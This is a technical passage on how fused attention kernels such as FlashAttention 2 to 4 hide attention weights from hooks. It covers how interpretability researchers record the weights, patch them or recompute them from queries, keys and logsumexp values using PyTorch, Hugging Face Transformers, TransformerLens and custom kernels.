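### From FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-4

Later versions kept the running maximum, sum and output, and changed how the work fits the hardware.

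The 2022 kernel reached only 30 to 50% of an A100's maximum arithmetic speed in the forward pass. It assigned each head of each text to a single processing unit, so one long text with 32 heads left most of the A100's 108 units idle. FlashAttention-2 (2023) also splits the text across units. It divides by ℓ only at the end, because operations outside matrix multiplication take about 16 times as long on this GPU as those inside it. It was about twice as fast as the original and reached up to 73% of that maximum.

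On the H100, however, FlashAttention-2 reached only about 35% of the maximum speed, according to ICLR Blogposts. FlashAttention-3 (2024) loads the next tile while it computes the current one, and overlaps the softmax of one tile with the matrix multiplication of another. It reaches up to 740 trillion operations per second on an H100, about 75% of the maximum, according to the software company Modular.

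FlashAttention-4 (Zadouri et al., March 2026) is designed for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. Each of a B200's processing units can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, the same as in the previous generation. For a tile of 128 by 128 scores and a head width of 128, the exponentials therefore take as long as the matrix multiplications, 1,024 cycles or about half a microsecond.

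FlashAttention-4 relieves this bottleneck by computing 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on other arithmetic units. In 32-bit precision, the polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the dedicated hardware. After rounding to bfloat16, the two results differ by at most one rounding step on 99% of inputs.

The new kernel also skips most rescaling. It corrects the old sum and output only when a rise in the maximum would require a correction by more than a factor of 256. In the four-score example, the rise from 3 to 5 requires a factor of only 7.4, so FlashAttention-4 would keep 3 as its reference. The sum would then end at 8.892 instead of 1.203, but the logsumexp would still be 3 + ln 8.892 = 5.185, and the output would still be 36.88. With these changes, the kernel reached up to 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, 71% of the chip's maximum.

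In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) replace the running maximum with a fixed reference where they can. Their kernel was 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4 across FlashAttention-4's own benchmark cases, but 1.5% slower on the causally masked forward pass, which language models use for prefill. It saves the inverse of the sum for the backward pass instead of the logsumexp, so code that relies on a saved logsumexp would need changes.

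Several versions of FlashAttention are in use in 2026, and the choice depends partly on the GPU. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains that FlashAttention-3 does not run on Blackwell GPUs because Nvidia removed the matrix instructions it uses. On those GPUs, PyTorch users can use a fused kernel from cuDNN, an Nvidia library, or FlashAttention-4 through FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for custom attention patterns. FlashAttention-4 is also available as a separate package for the H100 and Blackwell generations. Modular notes that many frameworks are still upgrading from FlashAttention-2.

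### What a hook can still read

Hooks can read a fused kernel's inputs and outputs, so in ordinary PyTorch code they can record every quantity listed earlier except the attention matrices. Queries, keys and values are in main memory before the kernel starts, and the head results are there when it ends.

Hooks can't reach the attention weights inside the kernel, and the kernel doesn't compute most of them in final form during the forward pass. After the first block of the four-score example, it holds 0.135 and 1 for the first two tokens. Their final attention weights are 0.015 and 0.112, but the kernel has already overwritten that block by the time it has the full sum. A modified kernel that copied each tile to main memory would save unfinished numbers that would need rescaling, and the storage problem would remain.

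Researchers also can't use an ordinary hook to change an attention weight, for example by setting it to zero to see whether the model's answer depends on it.

### What PyTorch returns

Most PyTorch models call fused kernels through `scaled_dot_product_attention` (SDPA), which takes queries, keys and values and chooses an implementation automatically. According to PyTorch's tutorial, the library's standard attention layers already use SDPA, so a model can run a fused kernel even if its author didn't request one.

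An early private version of PyTorch's scaled dot-product attention function had an option, `need_attn_weights`, to return attention weights. PyTorch's *Initial private SDP interface and naive composite impl* warns that returning them adds overhead with FlashAttention, which does not materialise them by default. The developers removed the option before making the function public for PyTorch 2.0 because the function was mainly meant to give users an easy way to call fused kernels, according to PyTorch's *Update SDPA API and make function Public*.

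PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention` returns one tensor, the attention output. Its reference code computes a variable named `attn_weight` but returns only the product of that variable and the values. When the function uses an unfused implementation, for example on a processor without a suitable fused kernel, the attention weights exist briefly in memory, but the caller still doesn't receive them.

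### What Hugging Face Transformers returns

Users of Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, request attention weights by setting `output_attentions=True`. The result depends on the attention backend, the code the library uses to compute attention.

Hugging Face's *Attention backends* (version 5.12 documentation) lists the main choices as SDPA (the default), FlashAttention-2, FlashAttention-3, FlexAttention and eager, the library's name for unfused attention. Eager builds the full attention matrix in memory and can return it.

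When a user asked for attention weights with SDPA, the library used to switch to unfused attention to return them. Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, a documentation change from 2024, describes a warning and a fallback to the slower eager code. The same fallback applied to `head_mask`, an option for switching off individual heads.

The FlashAttention backend didn't help either. In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user wanted to speed up Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and still get a timestamp for each word. The timestamp option turned on `output_attentions`, which Whisper's SDPA and FlashAttention code both rejected as incompatible, so it worked only with the eager backend.

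In version 5.12, an attention function returns its output and optional attention weights, so a backend built on a fused kernel can leave the weights empty. Users who need the weights should select eager attention themselves instead of relying on a fallback. They can do this when loading the model or switch later with `set_attn_implementation`, without reloading the model.

### What the flash-attn package returns

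Researchers can also call FlashAttention directly through its Python package, flash-attn. The function signature in the README for *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1* has no option for returning attention weights, but the code has one called `return_attn_probs`. Context7's *flash attention*, a digest of the package's documentation, labels this option as being for testing.

With this option on, the function returns the output, the logsumexp of each row and a matrix of attention probabilities called `S_dmask`. According to the digest, the scaling of these probabilities may not be accurate, probably because the kernel computes most of a row's exponentials before it has the row's final maximum and sum. The option is therefore a poor way to record attention weights. The logsumexp is more useful because it can be combined with the queries and keys to compute the weights afterwards.

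## Recording everything with unfused attention and hooks

The most direct way to record a transformer is to run it with unfused attention, so that hooks can copy every attention matrix along with the activations. This is slower and needs much more memory, but the researcher gets a complete record and can change these values while the model runs.

### The case for a complete record

Researchers often can't tell beforehand which parts of a model matter for an answer. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, which compute about 26 million attention weights for a 100-token text, not counting the zeros above the diagonal. Someone who records only the heads known from earlier studies may find that those heads contributed to the answer but miss an unfamiliar head that contributed more.

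The other reason to record everything is to run causal tests. A large attention weight shows that a head moved information between two tokens, but the answer may not have depended on that information. To find out, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect (say, "France" and "Italy"), copy one activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. Searching a whole model requires repeating this test for every head and layer, so the software must be able to read and replace the activations of each one.

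Ameisen and colleagues count "exploratory, hypothesis-free analysis" among the main benefits of their attribution graphs, whose calculation draws on every attention matrix.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likeliest output tokens, and error terms that make up for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. An edge measures how much one node directly adds to another:

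$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature. The factor $w_{s\to t}$ sums over all the routes by which the source's contribution to the residual stream can reach the target without passing through another feature. When the two features are on different tokens, every route goes through at least one attention head, and that head's attention weight scales the contribution. Any head in the layers between the features may carry part of the contribution, so the calculation needs the attention matrices of all those heads.

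The three-token example from earlier shows why Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights at their recorded values. The attention weight from "sat" to "cat" is 0.67. If a feature doubles the value vector for "cat" and the weight stays frozen, "sat" receives 1.33 times the original value vector. In the real model, the same feature might also double the key for "cat". The attention weight would then rise to 0.94, and "sat" would receive 1.87 times the original vector. The effect would no longer be proportional to the feature, so no single number w could describe it. Freezing the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps makes each feature's input exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

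Software computes these numbers with a backward pass that treats the attention weights as constants. A fused kernel could in principle do the same, because its backward pass returns a separate gradient for the values, and the code could ignore the gradients for queries and keys. So although the graph depends on all the attention weights, computing it doesn't strictly require storing them. Researchers do need the matrices to change a single attention weight and run the model again, or to see which heads contributed to an edge, since each edge is a sum over heads.

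The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of the model's behaviour it explains by 20%. They then strengthen or suppress features in the real model and compare the effects with those predicted by the simplified model behind the graph. One layer after the change, the actual and predicted effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

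Freezing also means that the graphs don't show why a head linked two tokens. In one test prompt, a sentence mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and the next breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", probably with an induction head, but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made that prediction more likely. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature on the correct option but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

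Closing it requires explaining the attention scores. A score is the product of a query and a key, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one on each token. With about a hundred active features per token, one score in one head splits into around 10,000 pairs.

Recording every active feature can still miss a cause. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses for known names. A graph of active features omits them when they are suppressed, so the researchers had to compare prompts with known and unknown names to find them.

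### How a PyTorch hook works

A PyTorch model consists of nested modules, such as a layer, its attention part and its MLP. Each module has a function called `forward` that computes its output. Recording a module's output takes five steps:

1. The researcher writes a function that accepts the module, its input and its output.
2. The researcher registers this function on the module with `register_forward_hook`, and PyTorch returns a handle.
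3. When the model reaches the module, PyTorch runs `forward` and then calls the hook with the finished output.
4. The hook copies the output. If it returns a new value, PyTorch passes that value on in place of the original, which is how patching works.
5. The researcher calls `handle.remove()` to detach the hook.

PyTorch can also attach one hook to all modules at once, but PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* recommends this only for debugging and measuring performance.

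By default, a hook receives only positional arguments, not keyword arguments. An attention module may receive the residual stream as the keyword argument `hidden_states`, in which case a default hook does not receive it. A forward hook runs after `forward` has finished, so changing the input there has no effect on that module.

PyTorch calls these hooks only at module boundaries, so they can't access local variables inside `forward` unless the module returns them. Hugging Face's eager attention returns its attention weights along with the output, so a hook on the attention module can read them. But by then the module has already multiplied the weights by the values, so changing them doesn't affect the output. To test what happens when a head ignores a certain token, the researcher needs access to the weights between the softmax and the weighted sum.

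Hooks also depend on what a module returns. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that Llama and Qwen layers began returning a plain tensor instead of a tuple in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library. Before the change, code that took the first element of the output got the residual stream for all texts in a batch. Afterward, the same code got it for only the first text, often without an error message. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

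### TransformerLens: from reimplementing models to wrapping them

TransformerLens puts hook points inside the attention calculation. Its original class, HookedTransformer, was a separate implementation of the transformer with hooks on "every notable activation" (TransformerLens, *HookedTransformer.py*, 2026). Developers had to fit each new architecture into this code by hand, and in *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls this the biggest difficulty with the earlier versions. The library fell behind as new models appeared, and any difference from the Hugging Face version was a possible source of bugs.

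Version 3.0, released in April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which loads and wraps the Hugging Face model itself. For each architecture, an adapter maps Hugging Face's modules to standard parts, such as attention and MLP, and gives them uniform hook points. The release supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. HookedTransformer still works, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*.

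The two classes can give different activations for the same text. By default, HookedTransformer rewrote the model's parameters on loading, for example by merging the normalisation weights into the matrices that follow them. This leaves the predicted probabilities the same apart from rounding but changes many of the activations. TransformerBridge keeps the original parameters unless the user turns on a compatibility mode, so anyone comparing new recordings with old ones has to check this setting.

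Wrapping a model does not by itself expose the point between softmax and the weighted sum. For models such as GPT-2, which compute queries, keys and values with one joint matrix, the bridge runs its own attention code, in TransformerLens' *joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026). This code splits the joint matrix into three, computes the masked scores for all heads and passes them to a hook. It then applies softmax, passes the attention weights to a second hook, and multiplies the weights that hook returns by the values. Users can therefore change both the scores and the attention weights, but the library still reimplements attention for these models.

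The forward pass in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* calls Hugging Face's attention module and adds hooks only before and after it. This reproduces Hugging Face's output exactly, but leaves no place to change an attention weight before the model uses it.

TransformerBridge needs the eager backend to expose attention weights. It loads models with eager attention and 32-bit numbers by default, according to *AGENTS.md*, TransformerLens' instructions for AI coding agents. With these settings, the wrapped model's outputs typically differ from the original's by less than 0.00005, and TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* treats a difference of 0.0001 or more as a likely bug. Recordings in 32-bit format are twice the size of the 16-bit totals given earlier, but users can choose another format.

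nnterp, the library Dumas introduced, gets inside the attention module differently. It gives standard names to the parts of more than 50 Hugging Face model variants and builds on NNsight, another tool for reading and editing model internals. NNsight can reach local variables in a module's `forward` function, so nnterp can read and replace the attention weights while leaving Hugging Face's code in place. It also requires eager attention, and a new Hugging Face release can break it simply by renaming the variable. When a model loads, nnterp checks that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions change the output. These tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day, but Dumas cautions that subtler bugs can get past them.

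### Saving memory without leaving this approach

TransformerLens records a run with `run_with_cache`, which attaches a copying hook to every hook point unless the user names the ones to keep. The full set includes two n-by-n tables per head, one of attention scores and one of attention weights. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B and a text of 1,024 tokens, these tables would take 40 GiB in 32-bit precision, four times the earlier figure for attention weights alone at 16 bits.

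The easiest way to make the record smaller is to use `names_filter`, which lets the user keep, for instance, only the attention weights of three layers. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* also documents `stop_at_layer`, which shrinks the record by ending the run early when later layers aren't needed. Stopping early saves computation too, but with a filter alone, the unrecorded layers still build their full attention matrices. Someone who wants only the residual stream doesn't need eager attention and can put ordinary PyTorch hooks on a model with a fused kernel.

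A hook can also cut down a tensor before saving it. The function below keeps only the last row of each attention matrix, which holds the attention weights of the final token:

```python
rows = {}

def keep_last_row(weights, hook):
    rows[hook.name] = weights[..., -1, :].to("cpu")

bridge.run_with_hooks(
    text,
    fwd_hooks=[(lambda name: name.endswith("attn.hook_pattern"),
                keep_last_row)],
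)
```

At 131,072 tokens and two bytes per number, the last rows of all heads in Llama 3.1 70B take 1.25 GiB, compared with 160 TiB for the full matrices. Copying the rows to host memory allows PyTorch to free each full matrix. A PyTorch slice normally shares memory with the tensor it came from, so a hook that saves the slice without copying it keeps the whole matrix on the GPU.

Users who want the full matrices can set the cache's `device` to the CPU, which moves each matrix to host memory as soon as its layer finishes. This lowers peak GPU memory but not the total amount of data.

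None of these measures helps if the model's parameters don't fit on one GPU. TransformerBridge initially had no tested way to split a model across GPUs, but its current documentation includes a `device_map` option that leaves the splitting to Hugging Face's library. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically labels the parts of attribution graphs, ran Qwen3 32B on several GPUs in a similar way. This approach normally puts whole layers on different GPUs, so a hook receives complete tensors instead of pieces that have to be reassembled, as in tensor parallelism. The drawback is lower speed, because the GPUs work one after another on a single text.

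Peak memory for one layer still limits sequence length, because eager attention processes all heads together and a hook can discard part of a matrix only after receiving the whole matrix. Placing whole layers on different GPUs doesn't help, because each layer's matrices still have to fit on one GPU. In 32-bit precision, the scores and attention weights for one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, if held in memory together, would fill an otherwise empty H100 at 12,500 tokens, less than a tenth of the model's maximum context length.

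When a user asks TransformerBridge's `generate` function for a cache, it first generates the text, then runs the prompt and the new tokens through the model again in a single pass. The cache comes from that second pass, not from the decode steps that produced the text.

### Model sizes and text lengths in practice

Studies of this kind mostly use models far smaller than the largest available. Ameisen and colleagues applied their method to an 18-layer test model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Outside the large companies, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses Gemma 3 4B, and *CodeCircuit* (2026), which tries to predict from attribution graphs whether generated code is correct, uses Gemma 2 2B. *ADAG* mainly uses Llama 3.1 8B and reports tracing 10,000 short arithmetic prompts in about six hours on four GPUs, or about nine seconds of GPU time per prompt.

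The texts are also short. *CodeCircuit*'s pipeline skips prompts longer than 550 characters, which is about 140 tokens of ordinary English and probably more tokens of code. Rosser and colleagues say that many recent studies leave texts of more than 100 tokens to future work. They cite only three examples, but *CodeCircuit*'s limit is similar.

For such short texts, the graphs are a larger burden than the attention weights. At 140 tokens, the complete set of attention weights from Llama 3.1 70B would take only about 200 megabytes. A hundred active features per token would give 14,000 features and nearly 100 million pairs, although not every pair can form an edge. *CodeCircuit* keeps at most 8,192 features per graph to limit memory use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the 7,500 most influential, on the grounds that larger graphs fit poorly in memory and the remaining features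 are unlikely to matter. Both analyses therefore use a complete set of attention weights but only some of the features.

Rosser and colleagues extracted full attention matrices for texts of up to 20,000 tokens, but only from single heads of a 1-billion-parameter model. The matrix for a 20,000-token text takes 800 megabytes at two bytes per number.

Researchers who record everything can argue that many questions don't need long texts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes short contexts and controlled tasks as normal practice in interpretability, and calls texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge. Short prompts also have an advantage for causal tests. If two prompts differ in one word and have the same number of tokens, every activation in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Some mechanisms, such as induction heads, can operate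 within two sentences.

The reply is weaker for behaviour that appears only in long texts, such as finding one fact in a long document or returning to an early step in a long chain of reasoning. A mechanism may also look different in longer texts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Rosser and colleagues looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate attention on a few earlier passages. Their method picked out different heads at different text lengths, and the heads became harder to identify as length increased. The result comes from one small model, and they call for more research on it, but it is a reason not to assume that heads found in a short prompt have the same function in a long one.

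## Recomputing attention weights from queries and keys

Researchers can get attention weights from a fast run without saving them during the run, because the queries and keys determine every weight. A fused kernel reads these vectors from GPU main memory, where a hook can copy them. Researchers can then keep the vectors and compute the weights later, or compute a summary of the weights while the vectors are still on the GPU.

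### The recovery formula

For one head, let $q_i$ be the query of token i and $k_j$ the key of token j. The attention formula given earlier, written for a single entry of the matrix, is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The sum covers all tokens that token i can see. Its logarithm is the row's logsumexp, $L_i$, so the denominator equals $e^{L_i}$ and

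$$P_{ij}=\exp\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}-L_i\right)$$

In the earlier row with scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, the logsumexp was 5.185. The token with score 3 therefore has a weight of e^(3−5.185) = 0.1125. The other three weights are 0.015, 0.041 and 0.831, and all four sum to 1.

FlashAttention's backward pass applies this formula to whole tiles during training. A researcher can also apply it to a single entry, using one query, one key and the row's logsumexp. Without the logsumexp, software would have to compute every score in the row to get one weight.

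Code copied from a paper or library may need small corrections. *FlashAttention-2* leaves the division by the square root out of its printed algorithm for clarity. The internal attention code in PyTorch 2.6, as seen in Debian's copy of *flex_attention.py*, returns the logsumexp in base 2. For the row above, that value is 7.481, and using it in the formula without converting it gives a weight of 0.011 instead of 0.1125.

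### How much space the queries and keys take

Each head's scores are the product of two tables with n rows and 128 columns, one of queries and one of keys. The two tables have 256n numbers, however long the text is, while the attention matrix has n². For Llama 3.1 70B and a text of 131,072 tokens, the totals over all heads and layers are:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 160 TiB |
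| Queries | 160 GiB |
| Keys | 20 GiB |
| Logsumexps (four bytes each) | 2.5 GiB |

The queries and keys together take 180 GiB, about 900 times less than the matrices, and could cross one PCIe link in about three seconds. The saving is smaller for short texts. At 1,024 tokens, the queries and keys take 1.4 GiB and the matrices take 10 GiB. Below 144 tokens, the matrices are smaller.

### Getting the right queries and keys

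The formula works only with the vectors that the model multiplied. In Llama-style models these are the rotated queries and keys, but a hook on the module that produces queries and keys captures them before rotation. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) and the model rotates each by 30 degrees per position. If the tokens are three positions apart, the rotated vectors are at right angles, and their dot product is 0 instead of 1. Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise each query and key before rotating it, so a researcher who starts from the unprocessed vectors has to normalise them and then rotate them.

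Grouped-query attention also requires matching each query head to its key head. The kernel listed in *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) divides the query head's number by the group size and rounds down, so in Llama 3.1 70B, query head 19 (counting from 0) uses key head 2. PyTorch's reference code gets the same result by copying each key head eight times in a row. Code that instead repeats the whole list of key heads, from 0 to 7 and then from 0 again, produces an array of the same shape and raises no error, but it wrongly pairs query head 19 with key head 3.

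Checking that each row sums to 1 catches many of these mistakes, but only if the logsumexp comes from the model's own kernel. If a researcher recomputes the logsumexp from the wrong queries and keys, the rows still sum to 1. A better check is to multiply a few rows of recomputed weights by the values and compare the results with the head outputs that a hook recorded.

### Models with a different formula

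Some models change the score before softmax. PyTorch's *FlexAttention* gives the example of soft-capping, which Gemma 2 and Grok-1 use to keep scores from growing too large. With a cap of c, the model replaces each score s with

$$c\,\tanh(s/c)$$

With a cap of 20, one token's score of 5 becomes 4.90 and a second token's score of 30 becomes 18.1. Leaving out the cap would make the second token's weight relative to the first's more than 100,000 times too large. According to *triton_attention_helpers* in the serving engine vLLM, one common way of writing tanh overflows when the score divided by the cap exceeds about 88, which spoils the entire attention row, so vLLM uses a different form.

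Other models add a term to the score. ALiBi, for example, lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, using a different factor for each head. The recovery formula still works if the researcher adds the same term and uses a logsumexp that includes it.

In a sliding-window layer, the logsumexp covers only tokens inside the window, and all other weights are zero. Recomputation needs the exact window boundary, which varies between implementations. PyTorch's example sets the window to 1,024 and allows distances up to and including 1,024, so each token can attend to 1,025 tokens, including itself. Code that counts the token itself as part of the window allows only 1,024.

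A learned sink is an extra score, learned in training, that a head includes in the softmax sum without attaching it to any token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use one per head. If the sink has score b, the correct logsumexp is

$$L_i'=\log\left(e^{L_i}+e^{b}\right)$$

where $L_i$ covers only the real tokens. With a sink score of 3, the weight of the second token in the four-score row falls from 0.1125 to 0.101. The four weights then sum to 0.90 because the sink takes the rest, so a row sum below 1 is correct for such a model.

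For DeepSeek's models, a researcher may have only the compressed vector c that the cache holds for each token, and must then either expand it with the head's key matrix W or move that matrix to the query:

$$q\cdot(Wc)=(W^{\top}q)\cdot c$$

Fast decoding code for DeepSeek models often folds the key up-projection into the query, so a hook may capture a query much longer than the head width. The scores must still be divided by the square root of the original key's width. DeepSeek keeps position information in a separate, rotated part of the key, and the dot product of that part with the matching part of the query must be added before the division.

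### Recomputing a few rows

Recomputation is least demanding when it covers the rows for only a few tokens, such as the last token of the prompt or the tokens of a model's final answer. Each row needs one query and the keys up to that token. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Retrieving Attention Weights from scaled_dot_product_attention* describes selecting the queries of the k tokens of interest first, then computing a k-by-n table instead of an n-by-n one.

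For Llama 3.1 70B at its full context length, recomputing one row of attention weights in every head takes about 2 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, compared with 4 × 10¹⁶ for the full forward pass.

Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, recompute rows for a different purpose. They want to shrink the key-value cache by deleting tokens whose removal would hardly change a head's output. If a head's output is a, removing token j with weight $p_j$ and value $v_j$ changes it by

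$$\Delta_j=\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\,(a-v_j)$$

In the four-score row, the second token has weight 0.1125 and value 20, and the output is 36.88. Removing that token raises the output by 2.14, to 39.02. Zhang and colleagues sum the squared size of this change over a window of recent queries and delete the tokens with the lowest totals.

Their kernel reads keys and values one tile at a time, recovers the weights from the logsumexp and adds them to each token's total. For 8 queries and 128K tokens, it needed about 17 megabytes of working memory, compared with about 9 gigabytes for plain PyTorch code. On an A100, the speedup for scoring grew from 1.8 times at 4K tokens to 19.8 times at 128K. The whole prefill became at most 9.9% faster, since scoring is only a small part of it.

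Most of the 9 gigabytes probably held the differences between output and value, which the plain code stores as 128 numbers for every query, token and head. In a layer with 32 heads, these differences take 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number, while eight rows of attention weights take only 67 megabytes. A researcher who needs only the weights of a few rows can therefore use ordinary PyTorch code.

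### Recomputing whole matrices in chunks

To examine a full matrix, a researcher can compute it one head and one group of rows at a time. At 131,072 tokens, 1,024 rows of one head take 256 MiB at two bytes per number. Another user in the same forum thread recommends going head by head and normalising in place, so that the weights overwrite the scores and no second table is necessary. The function below does this for one head, with 32-bit arithmetic:

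```python
def attention_rows(q, k, lse, start, stop):
    # q, k: tokens x head width, after position encoding
    # lse: one natural-log value per token
    p = q[start:stop].float() @ k[:stop].float().T
    p *= q.shape[-1] ** -0.5
    p -= lse[start:stop, None]
    p.exp_()
    row = torch.arange(start, stop, device=q.device)[:, None]
    col = torch.arange(stop, device=q.device)
    return p.masked_fill_(col > row, 0)
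```

The researcher can plot each chunk, search it for large weights or save part of it, then reuse the memory.

Processing the scores in chunks reduces memory use but not arithmetic, which still grows with the square of the text length. Recomputing every score of Llama 3.1 70B at 131,072 tokens takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly half as many as attention used in the original run. Eight H100s at half their peak speed would need about three seconds if a fused kernel discarded each tile after use. At a million tokens, the same job would take about three minutes.

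### Running summaries

The kernel updates a running summary with a few numbers computed from each tile before overwriting the tile. The summary includes information from every attention weight, even though the kernel never holds the whole matrix.

One common summary is entropy, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention. Since the logarithm of an attention weight is $s_{ij}-L_i$, the entropy of a row is

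$$H_i=-\sum_j P_{ij}\ln P_{ij}=L_i-\sum_j P_{ij}\,s_{ij}$$

The last term is the row's average score, weighted by attention. For the four-score row it is 4.590, so the entropy is 5.185 − 4.590 = 0.595. Four equal weights would give 1.386, the maximum for four tokens. A kernel can compute the average score in the same pass as the head's output by averaging the scores along with the value vectors.

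Other weighted averages can be computed the same way. The kernel in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) computes how attention changes when the model's parameters shift slightly in a given direction. For each row, it rebuilds the attention weights one tile at a time from the saved logsumexp and uses them to average the changes in the scores. The published version supports only attention without a score cap.

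A kernel can average the attention weights in each 128-by-128 block and store only the means. For all heads of Llama 3.1 70B at full context length, this takes 10 GiB instead of 160 TiB. The means show roughly which parts of a text attend to which others, but one large weight in a block can produce the same mean as many small ones.

Column sums measure the total attention each token receives. They take only one number per token and head, or 2.5 GiB for the same text at four bytes per number. Under a causal mask, they are biased toward early tokens because more rows can attend to them. In the attention matrix for "The cat sat", the column sums are 1.36, 1.40 and 0.24. Dividing each sum by the number of rows that can attend to that token gives 0.45, 0.70 and 0.24, which puts "cat" much further ahead of "The" than the sums do.

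### Why column sums need the logsumexp first

A fused kernel can sum a row before computing the row's final logsumexp, because one correction factor rescales the whole running total. No single factor can correct a column's total afterwards, because its entries come from many rows, each with its own logsumexp.

Suppose one row has the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, and another has four scores of 0, so each of its weights is 0.25. Adding the second column's exponentials without normalising gives e³ + e⁰ = 21.09, which is 58 times the correct sum of weights, 0.1125 + 0.25 = 0.3625. For the first column, the totals are 3.72 and 0.265, which differ by a factor of 14.

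The simplest solution uses two passes. The first runs attention as usual and saves the logsumexp of every row. The second keeps one block of keys on the chip and goes through the queries that can attend to it, computing each tile's final weights and adding them down the columns.

In *Learning how to Forget*, Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed column sums for H2O, which keeps the key-value cache at a fixed size by deleting the tokens that have received the least attention. They found that none of the fast kernels derived from FlashAttention returned these sums, even though the sums take less space than the attention output. Existing H2O code used unfused attention, which they considered much too slow in practice. They wrote a kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programs, and ran it beside the fused attention kernel from FlashInfer, a library for running models.

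They do not time this kernel separately. In their training runs with Qwen3 4B on four A100s, steps with H2O took 1 to 4% longer than steps with simple rules that need no column sums. The small difference is encouraging, but training steps include a lot of other work, and each attention call covered a cache of at most 32,768 tokens. The extra time could be a larger share of an ordinary prefill over a longer text.

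Seeger and colleagues also describe, but have not implemented, a single kernel that computes both the output and the column sums. For each block of queries, it would keep all the tiles until each row's logsumexp was final, then correct them and add them to the column sums. They expect this to be a simple addition to existing kernels. But the tiles for 128 queries and 32,768 keys take 8 MiB at two bytes per number, far more than the on-chip memory of one A100 processing unit. The kernel would probably have to move tiles to main memory or compute them twice, so the gain over two passes is uncertain.

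Researchers who want only the sums can use z-lab's open-source package *Flash-ColReduce* instead of writing a kernel. It takes queries and keys and returns the sum, mean or maximum of each column of the attention matrix, with or without a causal mask. Its memory use grows linearly with text length. It does not return the attention output, so it runs in addition to the model's normal kernel.

### What FlexAttention can return

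FlexAttention lets users change attention scores inside a fused kernel without writing GPU code. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024), the user supplies a function that takes a score and its position (text, head, query and key) and returns a score. PyTorch compiles this function into the kernel.

The function can't record the scores it processes. It can read from other tensors, but PyTorch's compiler rejects functions that change them. In *Flex Attention return score values*, a post on PyTorch's forum, a user tried unsuccessfully to write the scores to a tensor outside the function, either to plot them or to sum their columns. In the 2.6 source, such an attempt raises the error "Mutations detected in score_mod". According to a comment in the code, PyTorch can't replay such changes. Even if it could, the function would save scores instead of attention weights.

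However, FlexAttention can return the logsumexp and the largest score for each row, which together give the row's largest attention weight without a second pass. In the four-score row, that weight is e^(5−5.185) = 0.83.

With the logsumexp, two ordinary FlexAttention calls are enough to compute column sums. Seeger and colleagues include this version as a baseline for their Triton code. It works as follows:

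1. Run attention normally and keep the logsumexp $L_i$ of each row.
2. Run it again with queries and keys swapped, the mask reversed, and $e^{-L_i}$ in place of the values.
3. Multiply each result by $e^{\tilde L_j}$, where $\tilde L_j$ is the logsumexp that the second call returns for token j.

The second call divides by the sum of the exponentials in each column, and the last step undoes that division:

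$$\sum_i P_{ij}=e^{\tilde L_j}\;\frac{\sum_i e^{s_{ij}}\,e^{-L_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ij}}}$$

For the second column of the two-row example, the second call returns 0.0172, and multiplying by 21.09 gives 0.3625, as before. The exponentials can overflow or lose precision in 16-bit arithmetic, so Seeger and colleagues first subtract the average logsumexp from $L_i$ and $\tilde L_j$. They report no timings for this version but estimate that it takes at most twice the computation of a single call.

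The score function can also block attention between two chosen tokens while the model runs, by setting their score to minus infinity. Ordinary hooks on a fused kernel can't do this. Softmax then redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens. Blocking the second token in the four-score row changes the output from 36.88 to 39.02. Setting its weight to zero after softmax, which is possible with unfused attention, would give 34.63. The two experiments test different things, so their results are not interchangeable.

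### Choosing a summary or keeping the queries and keys

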